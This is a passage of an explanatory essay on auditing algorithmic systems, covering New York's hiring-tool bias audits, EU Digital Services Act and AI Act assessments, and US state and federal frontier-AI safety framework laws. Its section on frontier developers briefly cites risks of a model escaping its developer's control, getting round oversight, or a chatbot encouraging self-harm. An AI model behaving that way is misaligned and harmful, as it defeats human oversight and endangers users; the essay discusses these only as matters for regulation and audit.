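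The law allows auditors to use test data if they judge that there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. The agency requires only that they describe where the test data came from and explain why they needed it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Applicants could learn little from either result about how the tool treats people.

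The auditors applied the impact ratio inconsistently. The law defines it as each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits at least one did, mostly because auditors had chosen a different group for comparison. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. They also couldn't find which job the tool was used for in 62%, though the law doesn't require that information.

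### How missing data can turn a pass into a fail

Applicants don't always state their race or sex. The auditor must report how many people were left out of the calculations for this reason, but doesn't have to report how the tool treated them. Auditors left out some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several of these they left out far more people than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

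*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives the limits for the impact ratio.

The city's résumé screening example can show the effect. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. Another 250 people did not give their race or sex. If we assume that race was missing for all 250, and leave the white selection rate unchanged, the impact ratio for Black applicants could take any of these values:

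| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |
| 80 were Black, and the tool selected 20 of them | 190 of 470 | 0.78 |
| All were Black, and the tool selected none | 170 of 640 | 0.51 |
| All were Black, and the tool selected all of them | 420 of 640 | 1.27 |

The published figure passes the four-fifths rule, but the second row fails it. That row is possible but not especially likely, because it requires Black applicants to withhold their race more than twice as often as everyone else, and the tool to select only a quarter of those who did. If the applicants who withheld their race had the same racial mix as the rest, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the tool had selected six or fewer of them.

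Across the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all those applicants belonged to one group. When the researchers assumed the same mix as among applicants with known demographics, the figure fell to 28%. They emphasise the larger number, partly because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their race aren't a random sample. That is a fair point, but 70% is the share of ratios for which the audits can't rule out a result below 0.8, not the share that actually fell below it.

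Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of people with missing data, which would narrow the range considerably. If the tool in the city's example had selected 120 of these 250 people and rejected the other 130, the worst case for Black applicants would be that all 130 rejected people were Black and none of the selected people were. The ratio would then be 0.63 instead of 0.51. An auditor with the tool's records could do this calculation in minutes.

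The agency forbids auditors from using software to guess applicants' race from other information. The ban is defensible because guesses would introduce errors, but it leaves auditors dependent on what applicants choose to disclose.

### What some auditors add

The law requires a bias audit to include tests for unequal impact but allows auditors to do more. BABL AI, which produced about 16% of the reports in the Gerchick study, is the clearest example of an auditor doing so. The criterion audit that Lam and colleagues at the firm designed for this law adds governance and risk criteria to the required statistics.

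Gerchick and colleagues also want published audits to name who reviewed the results and explain how the company acts on them. These additions address a weakness, because a table of ratios doesn't show whether anyone at the company looked at it or who could withdraw the tool.

However, the additional criteria don't fix the problems with the statistics. BABL AI's published summaries list the standards a tool "passed", and the firm gave passes to a matching tool made by Eightfold even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no failures of any kind in the firm's published audits. This doesn't prove that the firm was lenient, because clients may have corrected problems before the final report or dropped tools that were going to fail. But if every published result is a pass, readers can't use the results to tell good tools from bad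 ones.

Other companies made broader claims with less support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor's online dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, and all the results came from test data.

The city doesn't approve auditors, but its rules bar anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. A vendor can still arrange the audit of its own product. Auditors interviewed for the Groves study had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left enough room for interpretation for a company acting in bad faith to pick favourable data or obey only the letter of the rules. Their complaint that the law is too loose deserves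 some weight because many of them sell audits, and stricter rules would make their work harder, though perhaps also more valuable.

### How the city enforced the law

The law's penalties are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one costs $500 to $1,500, with each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counting as a separate violation. A year of daily use could cost an employer between about $182,000 and $546,500.

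In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called DCWP's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

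*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest published description of the review's method. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and performed about a fifth of those in the Gerchick study. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. DCWP had a formal workbook for investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had made little use of either.

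Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies were also unusual in that all of them had published something. The agency took them from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison is good evidence that the agency's checks were poor, but it does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

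Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers and received only two about hiring tools during the review period. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three quarters of their calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants who never received a notice may not know that software was involved, which would make it hard for them to complain.

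The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Null compliance makes the claim about non-compliance hard to accept or refute. The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, more thorough reviews of audits and checks that employers renew them every year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals leave the main gap open, because the agency has no audit to review when an employer doesn't publish one.

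The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The agency also has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but it is unclear whether employers have paid any, or whether more of them now publish audits.

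### Faults of this law and faults of conformity audits

Better drafting of the law could fix many of these problems without requiring a different kind of audit. The city could make employers register a compliant audit before using a tool, and keep every audit in one public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It could also require figures for each employer's own applicants, broken down by job and calculated at the cutoff the employer uses.

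Missing demographic data limits harm audits as well as conformity audits. A harm auditor who wanted to know whether a tool rejects more qualified Black applicants than white ones would lack the same data. By interviewing applicants, the auditor might learn who withholds their race and why, but not the missing totals.

Local Law 144 is also poor evidence about whether strict benchmarks work, because it sets no benchmark for the tool's behaviour. The auditor reports ratios, and only the city judges compliance, by checking whether the employer commissioned and published an audit. The legal minimum isn't quite an audit by Lam and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't end in a pass or a fail. Meta's housing settlement was a much better test of what an enforced benchmark can do, because it had numerical limits, an outside verifier and a supervising court.

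If the New York law set a pass mark of 0.8, the "culture fit" tool's ratio of 0.33 would be a breach. Employers would also have a stronger motive to choose flattering data or claim an exemption. Without registration and inspections, a pass mark might therefore reduce the number of published audits more than it reduced discrimination.

Even perfect drafting and enforcement would leave other faults. The law's statistics wouldn't show qualified people whom a tool rejected, or disabled applicants who gave up during a timed test. Lawmakers could add a measure for each, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. A tool can also do well in an audit and badly in a hiring process, because recruiters and other software make decisions before and after the tool does.

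Audit-washing is another risk. New York's law never required companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although early news coverage said it would. Most of the published audits couldn't have proved that.

Illinois instead prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice of its use, under amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Because the law prohibits the discrimination itself, an employer can't satisfy that prohibition by publishing a table of audit results. But rejected applicants still need evidence that a tool discriminated, and a well-designed version of New York's audits could supply some of it.

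## European rules that make harm assessment a legal duty

New York requires employers to publish figures without limiting what the figures may show, and Illinois bans discrimination but doesn't require an audit. The European Union has tried to combine auditing for harm with auditing for compliance. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to look for harms they may cause, including some that no other law forbids, and to hire an auditor to judge whether they met that duty. Its AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to assess risks to health, safety and rights before selling the systems, usually without an outside auditor.

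### The yearly cycle for large platforms

The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission's list includes services of Meta, Google, TikTok and Temu, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit. Each service goes through the same cycle:

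1. The company assesses its "systemic risks". Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the DSA's formal title, requires this at least once a year, and also before the company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. The company reduces the risks, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. The company hires an independent auditor, who judges whether it complied with its DSA duties, including the first two.
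4. If the auditor recommends changes, the company must make them or explain why it won't.
5. The company publishes the audit report, within three months according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can use the report in its supervision, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

Terzis and colleagues list four groups of systemic risk: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and other effects such as those on public health or gender-based violence. The DSA doesn't say how large any of these must be before a company has failed. The think tank CERRE notes in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* that companies also divide up the risks in their own ways, which makes their assessments hard to compare.

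### Auditing an assessment

A DSA auditor judges whether the company assessed harm adequately, but doesn't have to measure the harm itself. Suppose a video platform estimates that 2% of its teenage users see long runs of videos about self-harm, and rates the risk as medium. A harm auditor would try to find the true figure, perhaps with test accounts or volunteers' viewing histories, and whether the videos harmed anyone. A DSA auditor would check whether the platform was diligent in reaching its estimate and rating. If the true figure were 8%, a thorough DSA auditor might discover the mistake, but might also pass the platform if its method looked sensible and its records were complete.

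The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to carry out these audits, requires auditors to look beyond a company's paperwork. They must consider whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They must also consider whether the company's measures are effective, partly by comparing how it dealt with each risk before and after introducing them, a comparison that is the closest the rules come to a harm audit.

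However, auditors have to test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about the company's information or decide that tests are necessary. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers have published so much about recommender systems that any auditor should have such doubts. This seems right, since the regulation counts outside indications of risk as a reason for doubt.

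### How the grades work

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't change the result |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

All three require reasonable assurance. An auditor who can't reach it gives no conclusion and must explain why. The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

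This last rule makes the overall opinion almost useless. If an audit covered 50 duties, and each independently had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 95% of audits would end in a negative opinion. The actual results are similar. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 6% of conclusions were negative, but 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. One of these was X, which had no negative conclusions. Its auditor cited the number of open Commission investigations, which doesn't fit the regulation's definition of a negative opinion.

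### Who the auditors are and what they pass

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which companies published in late 2024. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 and found that auditors mostly made procedural checks. They checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a measure and kept its policies in line with the DSA's formal requirements. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

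KPMG's figures for the second round, in 2025, show how the duties on systemic risk fared:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, such as recommender systems | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

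Platforms did best on keeping documents, the duty least directly related to harm. They did worst on promptly telling people who reported content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. This duty is not in the table, and 43% of conclusions on it were negative. An auditor can prove that a notice was late, but has no agreed point at which a risk assessment becomes bad enough to fail. That is a likelier explanation for the results than platforms being so much better at reducing risks to democracy than at sending notices.

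KPMG describes a steady improvement between the two rounds, with positive conclusions rising from 72% to 79% and negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. Some of this improvement may be real, but the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, four services were new in the second round, and X had replaced the auditor that failed it. Wikipedia went from the only service with no negative conclusions to the one with the highest share of them, partly because its auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law and KPMG counted that verdict for every duty in the article. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has a stake in how people view the system, although anyone can check its count against the published conclusions.

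### Who decides what a vague word means

Many DSA duties depend on words such as "timely" or "frequently". Holznagel found that when EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" where Meta had supplied one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defines handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. It considers a user to post plainly illegal content "frequently" only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours.

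The same thing happened with the rule that platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and reports that EY took "reasonable certainty" at Meta to mean the age a user had stated. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 therefore counts as an adult. Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, but that doesn't help a child who lied about their age. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure.

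Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if they disagree with one another, as lower courts do. The delegated regulation gives this view little support, because it tells auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Holznagel's stronger argument is that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, and detailed rules made under a law can't reduce what that law requires.

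FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, showed that auditors can supply their own benchmark. It ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in clear language, and it disclosed the standard it applied. One advantage of the accounting firms' approach is that the public now knows about Facebook's 72 hours and seven violations, and regulators can object to them.

Auditors were just as cautious about testing. EY's reports, and KPMG's on TikTok, disclaim any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. Relying on a platform's account of its own system is risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok in which accounts that had never commented were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. They want auditors to create simulated users, such as accounts that behave like teenagers, and record what the platform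 shows them. Outside researchers developed this technique to find harm, but it could test compliance equally well. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have done more testing than they disclosed.

### What the Commission found where auditors gave no answer

In 2024 EY reached no conclusion on whether Facebook had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The Commission had opened an investigation of Meta that April, and EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms, recommends withholding a conclusion in such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

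In a press release of 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission stated that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk of such scams was, or studied common tactics such as faking public figures' endorsements of investments. Evidence suggests that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments.

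EY gave no opinion on any of this, so it wasn't wrong, and Meta can still contest the Commission's finding. But if the Commission is right, the weakness probably existed when EY did its first audit. After that audit was published in late 2024, the public waited about two years for anyone to give a verdict on the issue. Even the Commission's case is about whether Meta assessed and reduced a risk, and doesn't require measuring how much money users lost.

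TikTok and AliExpress followed a similar course. KPMG reached no conclusion on TikTok's main risk duties in 2024. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw users into repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. AliExpress's first auditor also reached no conclusion on systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that the Commission fined the company €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products.

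X's first audit shows that auditors could have reached conclusions on duties under investigation. FTI reached negative conclusions on two of X's systemic-risk duties even though the Commission was already investigating how X handled those risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, so we can't judge from that decision whether FTI was right.

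Holznagel sees no legal basis for an auditor to skip duties that are under investigation. The delegated regulation lets an auditor withhold a conclusion without enough assurance, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and set no limits on the audit. It is hard to see why another body's investigation should have prevented EY from judging the evidence it had.

Enforcement can sometimes lead to the measurements that audits lack. After a €200 million fine, the online marketplace Temu agreed to use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). It also agreed to examine whether its recommender systems help spread illegal goods. If Temu publishes those metrics, later auditors will be able to check them, rather than only whether a risk assessment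 exists.

### Who checks a high-risk AI system

The AI Act's method comes from product safety law. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

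Article 43 of the Act determines who does the assessment:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if it did not, or if no such standards exist | A notified body |
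| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country designates to assess products. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies evaluate high-risk systems in employment, education and law enforcement, but under Article 43, providers of those systems normally do this assessment themselves.

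The provider checks that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and appliances. Authorities can demand the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the system goes on sale.

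The maker of the hypothetical hiring tool described earlier would therefore carry out the assessment itself. It would have to identify foreseeable risks to applicants' rights, including discrimination, judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Setting thresholds in advance is better than the American DNA laboratories' practice of judging results without a pass mark. But the Act sets no figure like the four-fifths rule's 0.8, so the maker could choose a threshold that its tool already meets.

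### Harmonised standards and the delayed timetable

The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission requests from a European standards body and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows it, authorities must presume that the system meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence to rebut this. Providers of biometric systems can also avoid an outside assessor if they apply the standard in full.

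The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing them, to finish by April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, was released only in October 2025. At that point the bodies aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

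This delay is the main reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the maker of a hiring tool doesn't yet have to complete a conformity assessment. Researchers have studied how well the DSA's audits work, but they can't yet do the same for these assessments.

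### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act also contains a more open-ended study of harm, which falls on some of the organisations that use high-risk systems and not on the makers. Article 27 requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

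- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

A city council that wanted to use the hypothetical hiring tool would have to carry out such an assessment. A private retailer normally wouldn't, even though the tool could reject the same applicants. The council might notice a problem the maker had overlooked, such as that many of the council's applicants are disabled and would struggle with the timed video test.

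The council would then send its results to the national authority on an official questionnaire. Article 27 doesn't require anyone to pass or fail the assessment, or say how severe a risk must be before the council should abandon the tool. The assessment is therefore an impact assessment in the usual sense, whereas a conformity assessment must end in a declaration that the product complies. A conscientious council could find real problems while completing the questionnaire, but a careless one could fill it in with general remarks.

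### Whether a standards body can settle a question of rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that, under the first draft of the AI Act, standards bodies would do the real rule-making. They objected that these bodies are private, have little experience of fundamental rights and give civil society little influence. A standard can specify how to calculate the difference between men's and women's rejection rates, which groups to compare and how large a sample to use. But how large a difference is tolerable is a question about equality, which legislatures and courts normally decide. If engineers on a standards committee decide it instead, the presumption of conformity gives their decision much of the force of law.

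Defenders of the system reply that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights and to involve civil society, and that it can refuse to cite a poor standard. They add that the presumption covers only the AI Act, so a court can still find that a tool breaks discrimination law. They also argue that a committee can avoid the question of equality altogether by standardising how to measure without setting a limit.

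The last reply is the best answer to the complaint about legitimacy, but if the standard leaves the limit open, each provider will set its own. A provider has even less right than a committee to decide how much inequality the public should accept. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" where harmonised standards don't do enough to protect fundamental rights. Because the Commission answers to the elected European Parliament, it would have more legitimacy in setting a limit than a committee or a company. It would still need good evidence about harm to choose one.

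### Proposals to bring in outsiders

Civil society groups could supply some of that evidence if they had access. The DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from large platforms. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend this access to campaign groups and investigative journalists. They note that the AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right, and call for amendments that would open the data and models of at least the high-risk systems to third-party audits. The case for outside access is stronger under the AI Act than under the DSA, because most providers will assess themselves and outsiders may be the only independent check before an authority intervenes.

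The delegated regulation allows DSA auditors to draw on vetted researchers' published work but doesn't require them to. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) recommends that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, examine platforms' risk assessments critically and draw on analyses by academics and civil society. If those analyses showed a harm that a platform had left out of its assessment, the platform's auditor would have an official reason for doubt and would have to test the algorithms.

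Other proposals concern who does the audit. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives to letting platforms choose their own auditors. Rotation would not have prevented X from moving to a more cautious firm, because X could pick the replacement. A public body that assigned the auditor would have prevented that move, and it could also appoint researchers or civil society groups to work alongside the accountants. Terzis and colleagues warn, however, that large firms could hire these specialists as subcontractors and dilute their methods to meet tight deadlines.

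## Audits of frontier AI developers

The newest audit duties in the United States apply to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A developer writes a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do about them, and state law requires the developer to follow it. These risks are disasters that could kill or injure more than 50 people at once. The auditor has to judge the chance of something that hasn't happened, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool can count the qualified applicants it rejected.

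### What a safety framework contains

The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. California made them compulsory in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A framework is more concrete than the lists of AI principles that companies used to publish. Under SB 53 it must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

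- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe
- the safeguards it applies when a model could
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company
- its use of outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including a model that gets round its oversight

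The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

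This definition leaves out harm that accumulates one person at a time. If a chatbot encouraged 500 people to hurt themselves in 500 separate conversations, no single incident would come near the threshold, and the framework wouldn't have to cover that harm.

Suppose a developer tests each new model on 100 practice computer networks. In its framework, the developer promises that if a model breaks into more than 30 of them without help, it will sell that model only to vetted customers. A new model breaks into 45 without help, and the developer sells it to everyone. The developer has broken its promise. If the framework had set the threshold at 60, the same sale would not have broken the promise.

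### Making a company answerable to its own document

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading ones, but the law makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding.

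The company can still change what it promised. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the invented example, the company could see the score of 45, raise its threshold to 60 and then sell the model. Publishing the justification might be embarrassing, but nobody has to accept it. The 30 days also seem to run from the date of the change, so the model could be on sale before anyone outside the company knew that the threshold had changed.

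A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make those promises vague. A developer can hardly breach a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards to dangerous models". SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to thresholds but doesn't require them to set a numerical threshold.

New York's RAISE Act goes slightly further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the act its present form, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" nearly the same ten subjects. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, aligned the act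 with California's law. They take effect in January 2027 and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department could use those powers to require precise thresholds, though it may decide that the legislature wanted only transparency.

Neither state requires an audit. Advocates pushed for a requirement in both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but it was dropped from each. The states therefore depend on what companies and their staff report. Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They may not make materially false statements about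 catastrophic risks or about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California also protects employees who report a breach. In the invented example, a summary of the test needn't include the score of 45, though the state might learn about it from an engineer.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois was the first state to add an audit requirement, in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audit duty starts in January 2028, which gives developers time to prepare. The duty to have a framework starts the same day as the audit duty.

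The exact wording matters here. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section contains the duty to write and follow a framework, along with the duties to publish risk assessments and avoid false statements. The auditor's report must cover:

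1. whether the developer has "substantially complied"
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the company could improve its compliance
3. the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
4. the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest

No item on this list covers whether the framework is good enough. The word "adequacy" appears in the section only where the framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before releasing a model. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place without judging whether it reached the right conclusion. European platform auditors have a similar task when they judge how diligently a company assessed its risks.

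In the invented example, the Illinois auditor should report the unrestricted sale as a material deviation if the threshold was 30, but report substantial compliance if it was 60.

The audit also covers the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, because the ban is in the same section. If a company publicly called its model harmless while its own tests suggested otherwise, an auditor who checked the whole section would have to examine the evidence of danger. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith limits when this would happen, and auditors may well prefer to leave such questions to the attorney general.

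To protect the auditor's independence, the law prohibits financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so if we classify audits by contract, this "third party" is doing a second-party audit. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", although the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The provision mentions materials but not staff or systems, so it is unclear whether an auditor can insist on interviewing engineers or testing a model.

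The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but almost none exist yet for safety frameworks. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. If they don't, two auditors could reasonably disagree about what "substantially complied" means.

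### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

A bill in Congress would separate the two questions that Illinois combines. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no progress since the bill's referral to two House committees.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines two sizes of company using figures from the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework, much like Illinois's audit but with an explicit right of access to personnel and systems. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

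A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Such a developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, both for models the developer uses internally and for those it releases. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

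An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, described in the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have assigned both the compliance audit and the harm audit to licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act lets an unlicensed auditor do the compliance audit, which is easier to specify.

The duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Who writes the benchmark | What an outside auditor checks | Is the framework's adequacy in scope? |
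|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nothing, as no audit is required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, "in detail" | Nothing, as no audit is required | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, on subjects the law lists | Whether the developer met the law's duties and followed its framework | Not among the required findings |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer, above a federal minimum | Whether the developer followed its framework | No |
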